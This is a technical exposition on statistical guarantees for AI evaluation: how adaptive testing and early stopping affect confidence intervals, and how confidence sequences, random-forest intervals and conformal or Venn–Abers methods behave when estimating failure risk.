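A 95% interval misses the true value in 5% of studies if the tester looks at it once, after a number of tests fixed in advance. With five equally spaced looks, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 14%. With 20 looks it is about 25%, and it approaches 100% as the number of looks grows. Suppose a system's failure risk equals the agreed limit, and the developer stops as soon as the interval lies entirely below that limit. With up to 20 looks, the developer will wrongly claim success in about one study in eight, instead of one in 40 with a single look.

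Stopping once the interval is narrow enough can also mislead, even though the rule doesn't favour either conclusion, because the estimated width for pass/fail results depends on the estimate itself. Suppose the true failure risk is 5%, and the tester runs at least 30 tests and stops once the normal interval is within ±5 points. In 21% of studies, the first 30 tests contain no failures, so the interval has zero width and testing stops. A fixed plan of 73 tests, which typically gives about the same precision, ends without a failure in only 2% of studies.

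### Why the forest proof breaks down

Wager and Athey apply the central limit theorem to the forest's Hájek projection, whose terms are independent and identically distributed only if the training examples are. In adaptive testing, the terms are neither, because the first result affects the forest both directly and through every later choice of task, while the last result affects it only directly. The examples are also not interchangeable, so a random subsample of 100 results from an adaptive study of 1,000 does not resemble an adaptive study of 100, and averaging over subsamples no longer means what it did in the proof.

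Honest trees also lose their protection, because the task profiles can now reveal outcomes. If the tester repeats a task only after a failure, a profile that appears twice means that the first attempt failed. The repeat may land in the half of the data used to place the cuts, while the original failure lands in the half used to compute the averages. The cuts then depend on an outcome that should not affect them.

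Algorithmic stability doesn't solve the problem, because it only limits how much the prediction changes when one result changes and the others stay the same. In adaptive testing, changing one result can also change which tests are chosen next, and therefore the later results.

### When the number of tests is unpredictable

A different central limit theorem allows for adaptive choices. It applies to sums of martingale differences, which are terms that each average zero given everything that came before. If a task type has a failure risk of p, each result's deviation from p is such a term, whatever the tester's reason for choosing that type. But the theorem also requires the total variance to be nearly the same each time someone repeats the study. The variance depends on how many tests the type receives, so that number has to be predictable.

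Tze Leung Lai and Ching Zong Wei published a condition of this kind in 1982, now known as stability (here "sampling stability", to distinguish it from algorithmic stability). If N is the number of tests that type k receives out of T, there must be a non-random number n* such that

$$\frac{N_k(T)}{n_k^*(T)}\;\to\;1\quad\text{in probability}$$

*On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) explains that, under this condition, the usual normal intervals are valid despite the adaptive choices.

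Sampling stability can fail even when no task type's failure risk changes. Suppose a tester runs n tests of one type and, if the failure rate exceeds a threshold, runs 9n more. If the true risk equals the threshold, about half of all studies end with n tests and half with 10n, however large n is. The standardised error of the final estimate then averages −0.27, when it should average zero. The 95% interval still contains the true risk 95% of the time because of a symmetry specific to this rule, but it is too low in about 3% of studies and too high in about 2%.

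Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, prove that normality can also fail under bandit algorithms, standard rules for directing trials to promising options. Thompson sampling, one such rule, chooses each option with the current probability that it is the best. Suppose a tester uses it to look for failures, and two task types have the same failure risk. After a large first round, chance alone decides which type looks riskier. Type A's share of the second round is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, apart from any limits the tester sets, and larger rounds don't make it more predictable. The estimated difference in risk between the two types is asymptotically normal if their risks differ but not if they are equal.

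Exact ties are rare, but near ties cause the same problem in samples of realistic size. In simulations with 25 rounds, Zhang and colleagues found coverage below 95% when the difference between two options was small relative to the noise, even though each option always had at least a 5% chance of being selected. Near ties are likely in AI testing because a reliable system can have similar, very low failure risks on many types of task.

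Later work describes more precisely which rules are safe. *Thompson sampling* (2026) proves that, for a general version of the algorithm with normally distributed noise, the number of tests an option gets is predictable, or stable, exactly when the option is not tied for best. A similarly complete description for pass/fail results is still an open problem. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) restores stability by increasing the uncertainty the algorithm assigns to its estimates, and *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) does so by adding a bonus to each option's estimated average. Even a stable option can have a poor interval, because bandit algorithms soon begin to test unpromising options only rarely, and a handful of pass/fail results is too few for a normal approximation.

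### How adaptive evaluations of language models report uncertainty

Computerised adaptive testing, long used in licensing exams for nurses and doctors, gives harder questions to stronger candidates. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, applied it to 38 language models, using 2,815 medical questions calibrated on more than 40,000 students. The method assumes that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

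$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Each answer adds a²P(1−P) to the information about θ, so the most useful questions are those the model has about an even chance of answering. Testing stopped once the standard error of θ reached 0.3. This took 1.3% of the questions, or about 37, and the results had a correlation of 0.988 with those from the full set.

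The models ranged from very small to very large, and even a rough test can rank such a varied group, so that correlation is less reassuring than it looks. For a single model, a standard error of 0.3 gives a 95% interval of ±0.59. On a typical question that the model is estimated to have an even chance of answering correctly, that interval covers success probabilities from 36% to 64%.

If the formula, the question parameters and the prior distribution for θ are right, a Bayesian interval needs no correction for choosing questions adaptively or for when testing stopped. The same answers support the same conclusions under any rule for choosing questions and stopping that uses only those answers. The interval's validity then depends on the formula rather than on random sampling. Zheng and colleagues checked the formula's assumptions on the students' answers, and they caution that this does not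 show that language models have a human-like structure of abilities.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, use a similar formula, with an allowance for guessing, and estimate a model's ability on the 5,600-question HellaSwag benchmark from 41 questions on average. At each step, their program picks at random from the five most informative questions, so all the others have no chance of selection. A tester who doubts the formula therefore can't reweight the results instead. Li and colleagues also discard questions that more than 95% of models answer correctly, because these do little to distinguish models by ability, but they are some of the most important questions for someone worried about rare failures on easy tasks.

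Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, rank language models and keep testing until they are 95% confident about the order of each neighbouring pair or the budget runs out. They recalculate this confidence after every item using a normal approximation. With 2% of the items, 99% of the confident orderings agreed with the full benchmark. However, the method declared 51% of pairs to be ties, compared with 26% on the full data. The budget of about 20 items per model tended to run out before the confidence rule was met, so the experiment was a weak test of whether repeated checking inflates errors. Balkır and colleagues acknowledge that their rule controls the error for each pair separately, and that with five models the chance of at least one wrong ordering can reach 18%.

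Active testing chooses questions at random but gives higher probabilities to those that a second model predicts will be informative, then reweights the results to remove the bias. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with uniform random sampling. They also used a bootstrap to judge the accuracy of a single run, but their nominal 95% intervals for the size of the error contained the true value only 88% of the time. The bootstrap treats the weighted results as independent, which they are not, and the researchers note that it has no theoretical guarantee. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), whose estimates are also unbiased, reports needing 22.9% fewer expert annotations on average for the same precision.

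### Weighting by recorded probabilities

If a tester records the probability of each choice before making it, valid intervals for a benchmark average are possible without trusting any model of the answers. The method by Wu and colleagues described earlier works this way. In each round t, it calculates

$$\phi_t=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_t(x_j)+\frac{F_t-f_t(x_t)}{N\,q_t}$$

Here N is the number of questions, f is the predicted failure risk before the round, F is 1 if the system fails the chosen question and 0 if it passes, and q is the recorded probability of choosing that question. The final estimate is the average of φ over all rounds. Like the doubly robust average, it corrects predictions with weighted errors, but its predictions and selection probabilities can change after every result.

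Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions with an average predicted risk of 8%. The tester picks a question with a predicted risk of 30% and a selection probability of 0.004, four times the uniform rate. A failure gives φ = 0.08 + 0.7/4 = 0.255, and a pass gives 0.005. The value of φ varies widely from round to round, but its expected value given all earlier results is the true failure rate. The errors are therefore martingale differences, and the average of φ is asymptotically normal if their variance stabilizes. The predictions could come from a forest that the tester regrows after each result, and bad predictions would only widen the interval.

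Every question must also have some minimum chance of selection. Wu and colleagues suggest spreading 5% of the probability evenly over all questions, which in this example gives each at least a one in 20,000 chance per round. If a question with that minimum chance and a predicted failure risk of 2% is selected and the system fails it, φ for the round is 19.7, or a failure rate of 1,970%. Over 500 rounds, that single result raises the estimate by 3.9 points. Suppose half the questions have the minimum chance and the system would fail 2% of those. In 78% of studies the tester finds none of these failures, and the estimate is about one point too low. In the rest, at least one such failure raises the estimate sharply. A bell curve describes the spread of these estimates badly, so a tester concerned about rare failures should set a much higher minimum, even though this gives up some of the savings.

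Actual coverage was close to 95% in tests on 2,200 language models with 100 runs each, using benchmarks with plenty of failures. It fell short by less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets. A simple bound that doesn't use the normal approximation and is guaranteed to hold at any sample size gave an interval of ±1.57 after 1,200 questions, which is wider than the whole range from 0 to 1.

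The original method can waste draws by picking the same question twice. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, prevent these repeats and warn that doing so carelessly can severely reduce coverage. Their first variance estimate was sometimes too small, so they added a correction. Across eight datasets, choosing questions adaptively improved precision in some cases and reduced it in others.

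### Single task types, batches and fresh samples

These methods estimate an average over a benchmark. For a single task type, the tester can also divide each result by the probability π that the rule would choose that type in that round. This removes the bias, but each round then has a variance of about σ²/π, where σ² is the variance of one result, so the variance is very large when π is small. If π drifts unpredictably, so does the total variance, and the estimate can again fail to be normally distributed.

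Vitor Hadad and colleagues, including Wager and Athey, published a solution in 2021. In its simplest form, it weights each round by √π, where π is the probability of choosing the test in that round. Every weighted term then has about the same variance, which makes the variance of the total predictable however the tests are allocated. The weighting reduces precision somewhat, and the method requires that the probabilities not fall to zero too quickly. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, it produced too many false positives with fewer than about 300 observations but worked properly with about 500 or more.

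Zhang and colleagues propose analysing each batch of tests separately. The selection probabilities are fixed within a batch, so its results are independent given the earlier batches. The tester calculates the standardised difference between two options in each batch, adds these up and divides by the square root of the number of batches. The result is approximately normal even if the options are equally good. The method still works if the overall success rate changes between batches, as long as the difference between the options stays the same. Its false-positive rate was more reliable in small samples, but it was slightly less likely to detect a real difference. Every batch must be large enough for a normal approximation, which is hard to achieve when failures are rare.

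The simplest remedy is to search for failures in any way at first, then draw new tasks at random from the target workload and calculate the interval from those alone. The tester can still use the adaptive results to train a forest for the prediction-powered average. This approach requires extra tests, many of which will be routine tasks that the system passes.

### Intervals that remain valid at any stopping time

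A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each test, that all contain the true value with at least 95% probability. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, state the requirement as

$$P(\text{there is some } t\ge1 \text{ with } \theta\notin C_t)\le0.05$$

A tester can therefore look after every result and stop for any reason.

One way to construct such a sequence is to bet against each possible value of the failure risk. To test the claim that the risk is at least 1%, the tester starts with a capital of 1 and stakes all of it on the system passing each test, at odds that would be fair if the risk were exactly 1%. A pass multiplies the capital by 1/0.99, and a failure reduces it to zero. If the claim is true, these bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. If it does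 reach 20, the tester can reject the claim with 95% confidence. If the tester stakes only half the capital on each test, the capital grows more slowly, but a failure only halves it. The table compares the two strategies with the exact binomial bound for a number of tests fixed in advance.

| Method | Tests needed to show a risk below 1%, with no failures | With one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bound, number of tests fixed in advance | 299 | 473 |
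| Betting everything | 299 | Impossible |
| Betting half | 595 | 734 |

In the second row, the freedom to stop at any time requires no extra tests if the system never fails, but a tester who expects an occasional failure needs many more tests. These bets remain valid if the tester switches between task types in response to results, as long as each test of the type in question is a new random draw and the system does not change.

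Betting also works with unequal selection probabilities. *CELEUS* (2026) combines it with a weighted correction like the one above and reached its target precision with 54–62% fewer evaluated samples than the methods it was compared with. The basic interval covers the average over a fixed pool of questions. To cover the wider population, the method adds a margin that depends on the size of the pool, not on how many of its questions the tester runs. If the tester allows this step an error probability of 1%, the margin for a pool of 1,000 questions is about five percentage points on each side.

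Hsu and Shekhar show that very uneven selection probabilities slow the process down, because the bettor must stake less to avoid being bankrupted by a rare choice with a huge weight. In some of their experiments, choosing questions uniformly at random worked better than the more elaborate rules. Stopping early can also reduce the amount of testing. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) identified the top three of 395 language models on the MMLU benchmark using 6.2% of the full evaluation, mostly by dropping models as soon as they were clearly not in the top three.

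### Reusing a benchmark and patching the system

A confidence sequence does not protect a developer who keeps changing the system to suit the same questions. Nie and colleagues distinguish this problem from adaptive data collection, because the analyst is adapting to a fixed dataset. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a system, each with a true success rate of 80%, and tests them all on the same 500 questions. If their results are independent, the best version will score about 83.3% on average, and its 95% interval will contain the true rate only about 60% of the time. The exaggeration is smaller if the versions tend to fail the same questions.

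The score may still be correct for benchmark accuracy, but it overstates generalized accuracy. If the developer built all 20 versions before seeing any scores, widening the intervals to ±5.4 points with a Bonferroni correction would account for this. The correction doesn't work if the scores of earlier versions guided the design of later ones. In that case, a valid interval requires questions that played no part in development and are used only once.

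Patching adds another problem if the developer reruns only the failed tasks. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of failing each attempt at any task. In 1,000 tasks it fails about 50. The developer applies a patch that does nothing and reruns those 50, and two or three fail again. Combining these results with the 950 old passes gives a failure rate of about 0.25%, one twentieth of the true rate. A real patch may also break tasks that the system used to pass, and rerunning only the failures would not reveal this. If a forest is trained on the combined records, its training data come from two different systems.

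Running fresh tasks after every patch is better but still not enough if the developer repeats the process until the system passes. Suppose the developer patches the system after each failure and releases it after 299 passes in a row, which would normally show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%. If the true risk is just above 1% and the patches do nothing, the system will still pass eventually, after about 1,900 tests and 19 patches on average. The 95% guarantee applies to a single version, but the developer has tested about 20. Dividing the permitted 5% error among ten versions agreed in advance would restore the guarantee, but each version would then need 528 passes in a row.

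### Forests grown on adaptive data

No published theorem seems to establish a normal limit for random forests grown on adaptively chosen tests. *Modified Causal Forests for Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2018) gives the conditions of Wager and Athey's theorem for "the case of i.i.d. sampling". Mayala and colleagues also assume that tasks are spread uniformly over the feature space, which is false if a tester concentrates on profiles where failures seem likely.

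The theorems for bandit algorithms don't cover forests, because they apply to averages for a few fixed options, while a forest chooses which tasks to average after seeing the data. The martingale theorem requires each result's weight to be set before the result is known, but in a forest that weight depends on how many later tasks fall in the same leaf. A theorem for forests would probably need something like sampling stability around x, so that the number of tests near that profile is predictable. It would probably also need a way to stop outcomes from influencing the cuts through the choice of later tasks.

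To check a particular rule for choosing tests, a tester can treat the fitted forest's predictions as the true risks, simulate the adaptive study many times, and count how often the intervals contain those risks. The simulation can reveal a bad procedure, but good coverage in it doesn't prove that the procedure is sound. Zhang and colleagues point out that such resampling methods are unreliable near ties.

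Testing in two rounds avoids the main difficulty. The tester runs the first round in any way and uses its results to grow trees, then fixes the selection probabilities and draws the second round at random. Only second-round outcomes go into the leaf averages. Once the second-round profiles are known, every weight is fixed before the outcomes arrive, so the ordinary central limit theorem applies as long as a few results don't dominate the average. The interval is for the weighted average of the success probabilities of the tasks in the leaves, so it covers μ(x) only if those tasks are similar enough to x. If the rounds are the same size, leaving out the first-round outcomes makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large as it would be if all the outcomes counted. An honest forest normally avoids this loss by swapping the roles of the two halves, but the tester can't do that here because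 the second-round profiles depend on the first-round outcomes.

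## Guarantees that do not rest on the normal limit

Even with freshly drawn random tests, a forest's interval covers μ(x) only if the tasks that share leaves with x are similar enough to x. Some methods need neither that assumption nor a large sample. They work with any forest, honest or not, and several give exact guarantees with a few hundred tests. However, none of these methods guarantees an interval that covers μ(x).

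### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's prediction into a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, begin with the simplest version, split conformal prediction. For a forest that predicts passes and failures and a target of 95%, it has four steps:

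1. Grow the forest on one part of the test results and keep the other part for calibration.
2. Give each calibration task a score equal to one minus the probability that the forest assigned to the actual outcome. If the forest predicted success with probability 0.92, a pass scores 0.08 and a failure scores 0.92.
3. Sort the m calibration scores and take the ⌈0.95(m+1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. With 1,000 calibration tasks, this is the 951st.
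4. For a new task, include every outcome whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

The guarantee requires the calibration tasks and the new task to be exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives a short proof based on ranks. If there are no ties, the new task's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest 951 with probability 951/1,001, just over 95%. Ties can only raise this probability, and the proof holds however poorly the forest predicts.

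For a pass/fail outcome, the set can contain a pass, a failure, both or neither, and it gives very little information about the success probability. Suppose every task has a success probability of 0.92 and the forest predicts exactly that. About 80 of the 1,000 calibration tasks fail, so the 951st score belongs to a failure, and every new task gets the set "pass or fail". The same happens at 0.60. At 0.97, only about 30 calibration tasks fail, and every set contains only "pass". The set is the same at 0.999, although the failure risk is one thirtieth as high.

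These predictions are already perfect, so a better forest would not help. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, concludes that covering the outcome is "not a meaningful target" when outcomes are this noisy. The sets can still help sort cases. For example, *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) raises the estimated risk of patients whose set contains both outcomes.

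The 95% is also an average over tasks. If 90% of tasks are routine and their sets always contain the outcome, the sets for the other 10% could miss half the time. *Beyond Marginal Validity* (2026) warns that good average coverage can hide such systematic failures. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) uses standard inequalities to bound them. By Markov's inequality, for example, an average miss rate of 5% means that at most one task in ten can have a miss rate of 50% or more.

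Coverage also varies with the random choice of calibration tasks. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the exact distribution of coverage when scores have no ties. For a 95% target, actual coverage has a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points with 100 calibration tasks and 0.7 points with 1,000.

### Why no assumption-free interval for μ(x) can be narrow

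Barber asks whether an interval for the success probability itself could have a similar guarantee, holding for every possible distribution of tasks and outcomes:

$$P\bigl(\mu(X_{n+1})\in C(X_{n+1})\bigr)\ge1-\alpha$$

Here X is the profile of a new, randomly drawn task, so the interval only has to be right on average over tasks. A narrow interval cannot meet even this requirement. Barber proves that if profiles vary continuously, so that no two tasks share one, any such interval must also contain the task's outcome, 0 or 1, with probability at least 1−α.

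The proof in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues compares two worlds. In the first, the system has a 92% chance of success on every task. In the second, there is a fixed pool of 130 billion tasks. Each task's outcome is drawn once in advance, with the same 92% chance of success, and is the same on every attempt, so every μ(x) is 0 or 1. A tester who draws 16,108 tasks and one new task from the pool has at most about a one in 1,000 chance of drawing any task twice. Without a repeat, the data look exactly like those from the first world. An interval that works in the second world must contain the new task's outcome, 0 or 1, about 95% of the time. The same must therefore be true in the first world, where the right answer is always 0.92.

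Barber also calculates how long the intervals must be. If every task has the same success probability, and t is the smaller of that probability and the failure risk, the average length is at least

$$1-\frac{\alpha}{2t}\ \text{ if } t>\alpha,\qquad \frac{t}{2\alpha}\ \text{ if } t\le\alpha$$

for any α below one half. The table shows the minimum for 95% intervals.

| Success probability of every task | Minimum average length |
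|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 |

The formula does not include the number of tests, so running more of them would not lower the minimum. The 0.01 in the last row is still ten times the failure risk.

A forest interval from 0.88 to 0.96 has a length of 0.08, far below the minimum of 0.69. An interval that narrow must depend on an assumption about μ, such as Wager and Athey's limit on how fast μ can change between neighbouring profiles. The assumption may well be reasonable, but the test results alone cannot confirm it, because a smooth μ and an extremely jagged one can produce the same data. Justifying it requires knowledge of the tasks, for instance that adding one more easy sum to a question rarely turns a near-certain pass into a near-certain failure.

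Barber's result does not apply directly to whole-number ratings, because several tasks can share a profile. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that intervals still can't become narrow if tasks are spread over far more than n² profiles. For Zhou and colleagues' 16,108 questions, n² is about 260 million, while their scales allow more than 100 trillion profiles. Real tasks probably fall into far fewer profiles, but most of those profiles would still have too few tests for a useful interval of their own.

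### Grouping tasks by predicted score

A tester can get enough results per group by grouping tasks by the forest's predicted failure risk. The held-out count described earlier for a single low-risk group works for any risk ranges fixed in advance. Suppose 400 held-out tasks have predicted risks between 1% and 5%, and 12 of them fail. The observed failure rate is 3%, with an exact binomial 95% interval of 1.6% to 5.2%.

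This interval is valid at any sample size if the held-out tasks are independent random draws from the workload. It can also show that a forest's predictions are too optimistic, as it would if their average for the group were 1.2%. With a Bonferroni correction for ten groups, the interval would run from 1.1% to 6.2%. A tester who wants to check the group after every new result needs a confidence sequence instead.

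The interval is still only for the group's average failure risk, and the risk for an individual task can be far from that average. *Random Forest Calibration* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2025) describes two sources of error that apply here. Calibration loss comes from getting a group's average wrong, and grouping loss comes from differences between the tasks within a group. Held-out tests can measure calibration loss but provide little information about grouping loss.

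Narrower groups usually reduce grouping loss but leave fewer results for estimating each average. In Shaker and Hüllermeier's small example, one cut lowered the total expected loss from 0.50 to 0.38, while cutting until every group was pure raised it to 0.75.

Barber's construction uses a group's average failure risk to bound the risks of individual tasks. If the average is 2%, at most one task in 20 can have a risk of 40% or more, because a larger share would push the average above 2%. An interval from 0 to 40% therefore covers the individual risk of at least 95% of the group's tasks. Drawing the upper end at random between 0 and 40% preserves 95% coverage on average and halves the average length to 0.20, the minimum in the table above.

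In practice, the group averages are unknown. Barber trains a model on half of the data and forms about √(n/log n) groups by predicted score (41 for 16,108 questions). He then uses the other half to estimate each group's average cautiously. The resulting intervals are valid for every distribution, and their length approaches the minimum if the model's predictions converge to μ.

### Venn–Abers calibration

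Vovk and Petej, in *Venn-Abers predictors* (2012), use the held-out results to determine the groups. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls as the forest's predicted success probability rises. Each step is a group of tasks with neighbouring predictions, and its height is their success rate. For a new task, the tester fits the steps twice, adding the task to the held-out data first as a failure and then as a success. The two fits give the probabilities p⁰ and p¹.

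Suppose the new task joins a step of 400 held-out tasks with 388 passes, and adding it doesn't move the step's boundaries. Then p⁰ is 388/401 = 0.968 and p¹ is 389/401 = 0.970. The gap between them shows only how much one more result could change the estimate. The exact binomial interval for the success rate is much wider, running from 0.948 to 0.984 for a group fixed in advance with the same results.

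If the held-out tasks and the new task are exchangeable, the exact guarantee is

$$P\bigl(Y=1\mid p^{Y}\bigr)=p^{Y}$$

Whichever of p⁰ and p¹ matches the actual outcome is perfectly calibrated, but the tester does not know which one that is until seeing the outcome. The proof works because a correct guess gives the new task its true outcome, just as the held-out tasks have theirs, and the height of each step equals the success rate of the tasks on it. The guarantee averages over held-out samples and over all tasks that receive the same probability, so it does not imply that μ(x) lies between p⁰ and p¹ 95% of the time.

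*Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (van der Laan and Alaa, 2025) extends the method to other kinds of prediction. It shows that calibration is exact at any sample size when averaged over held-out samples, but only asymptotic given the particular sample a tester has. The asymptotic guarantee requires i.i.d. data and a number of groups that doesn't grow too fast. The paper also shows that exactly calibrated predictions can be uninformative. With one held-out task per group, the two probabilities can be 0 and 1, and with a single group, every task gets roughly the overall success rate.

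Shaker and Hüllermeier compared calibration methods for forests on 30 real datasets. Venn–Abers was among the best by expected calibration error, but so was a well-tuned forest with no further calibration. By Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, even a forest with default settings was in the top group, but Venn–Abers was not. No method improved the forests consistently, so a tester may gain more from using held-out tasks to check a tuned forest than from using them to adjust it.

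### Out-of-bag intervals for numerical outcomes

Some test results are numbers, such as the minutes an AI system needs for a task. An interval for the next result is more informative for these than for pass/fail outcomes, and a forest provides one with almost no extra computation. For each of the n training examples, the tester compares the outcome with the out-of-bag prediction, which uses only trees that were not trained on that example. The margin is the ⌈0.95(n+1)⌉-th smallest absolute error, which is the 950th when there are 999 examples. If that error is 12 minutes and the forest predicts 40 minutes for a new task, the interval runs from 28 to 52 minutes.

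*Stability of Random Forests and Coverage of Random-Forest Prediction Intervals* (Wang, Wu and Nettleton, 2023) proves that coverage approaches the target for i.i.d. data if the prediction errors have a continuous, well-behaved distribution. The theorem covers ordinary forests, with bootstrap samples and trees that are not honest. It relies on algorithmic stability and does not require the forest to converge to the right function.

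They also bound the coverage at a given sample size, but the bound is weak. For outcomes between 0 and 1, 16,108 examples and intervals extended by 0.05 on each side, it allows coverage to fall short by on the order of 20 percentage points, even with unlimited trees.

*Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (Kim, Xu and Barber, 2020) gives a firmer guarantee by changing how the interval is centred. For each training example, the method combines the example's out-of-bag error with the new task's prediction from the trees that did not use that example. A nominal 95% interval then has at least 90% coverage for any distribution and any sample size, and coverage in the paper's experiments was close to the nominal level. The guarantee requires the tester to draw the number of trees at random, because a fixed number slightly breaks the symmetry between the new task and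 the training examples.

The method builds on *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019), which shows that the usual intervals, centred on the full model's prediction, have no coverage guarantee without a stability assumption. A more conservative variant in the same paper guarantees the full 95% coverage.

### A conformal method built on a forest

Qiu, Yao and Yu (2026), in *Metric Conformal Prediction via the Conditional Expected Local Radius*, combine split conformal prediction with an honest forest. The outcomes can be numbers or more complex objects, such as networks or probability distributions. The forest is grown on half of the data and estimates how outcomes are distributed at each profile. The other half is used to set the threshold for the prediction sets, which can therefore be wider where outcomes vary more.

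Coverage averaged over tasks is exact at any sample size, by the usual rank argument. Coverage at the new task's own profile holds only asymptotically, under conditions on the trees and features that closely resemble Wager and Athey's. Outcome distributions must also change smoothly with the features, and the scores must have a continuous distribution at each profile. Pass/fail outcomes violate this last condition because they allow at most two scores per profile.

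The asymptotic guarantee is also not very informative for realistic datasets with many features. With 19 features and the most favourable settings, Qiu and colleagues' bound on the forest's error shrinks roughly like n^(−0.0036), so halving it would take about 10⁸³ times as much data. Their simulations are more encouraging. With 2,000 examples and one feature, coverage was close to the 90% target over much of the feature's range, but it fell short at the left edge and just past the point where the outcomes began to split into two clusters.

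### When the data are not exchangeable

All of these methods replace the large-sample argument with a strict requirement on how the data arose.

| Method | What it covers | Condition on the data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal set | The next outcome | Exchangeable | Exact, on average over tasks |
| Binomial interval for a score group | The group's average success probability | Independent draws | Exact |
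| Venn–Abers pair | The outcome's calibrated probability | Exchangeable | Exact, for an unknown member of the pair |
| Jackknife+-after-bootstrap | The next numerical outcome | Exchangeable | At least 90% for a nominal 95% |
| Ordinary out-of-bag interval | The next numerical outcome | i.i.d. | Approaches 95% |
| Qiu and colleagues' set at one profile | The next outcome at that profile | i.i.d., with smoothness | Approaches the target |

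Adaptive testing breaks these conditions, but this matters only if its results are used for calibration. In the first three methods, the forest can train on results from any kind of testing, as long as the held-out tasks are a fresh random sample from the workload. The out-of-bag methods use the same results for training and calibration, so all of their data must meet the condition.

Calibration questions from the same few benchmark sets are not exchangeable with a task from a new set. A tester with 63 sets could draw one calibration question at random from each and use the 61st smallest score as the threshold. This gives 95% coverage if the new set and the 63 are exchangeable, but it uses only 63 results.

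Coverage can fall far below its target when the condition does not hold. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) built conformal sets for predicting chronic kidney disease, with a target of 90%. The random forest's sets had 96.7% coverage on test data from the original source but about 21% on patients from a different one. Coverage for the other four models was also below 30% on those patients.

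If the mix of tasks changes in a known way, weighting the calibration scores can restore the exact guarantee. *Conformal prediction regions for dependent censored lifetimes* (2026) proves this for medical data in which some outcomes are missing and the probability of observing each one is known. Estimating those probabilities introduces an error that the exact guarantee does not cover. Calibrating separately within groups fixed in advance, such as age bands, extends the guarantee to each group but leaves fewer results per group.

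If the tasks change in an unknown way, the tester can only guess how much the guarantee weakens. If 10% of future tasks are of a completely new kind and the rest are as before, guaranteed coverage falls from 95% to 85.5%, since the sets could miss on every new kind of task. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) still uses Venn–Abers to predict when drivers will change lanes. It acknowledges that the guarantee does not strictly hold there, but treats the width of the pair as a useful sign of uncertainty.

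For results that arrive over time, *DistMatch* (2026) uses trees to match each new case with similar earlier ones, and its coverage bound handles cases without a match separately. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a more general approach in 2021, which makes the prediction sets larger after a miss and slightly smaller after a success. The long-run share of misses then approaches 5% for any sequence of results, even one an adversary chooses. This guarantee applies to the whole sequence rather than to any particular task, so a rule that returned "pass or fail" for 19 tasks out of 20 and an empty set for the other would also meet it.
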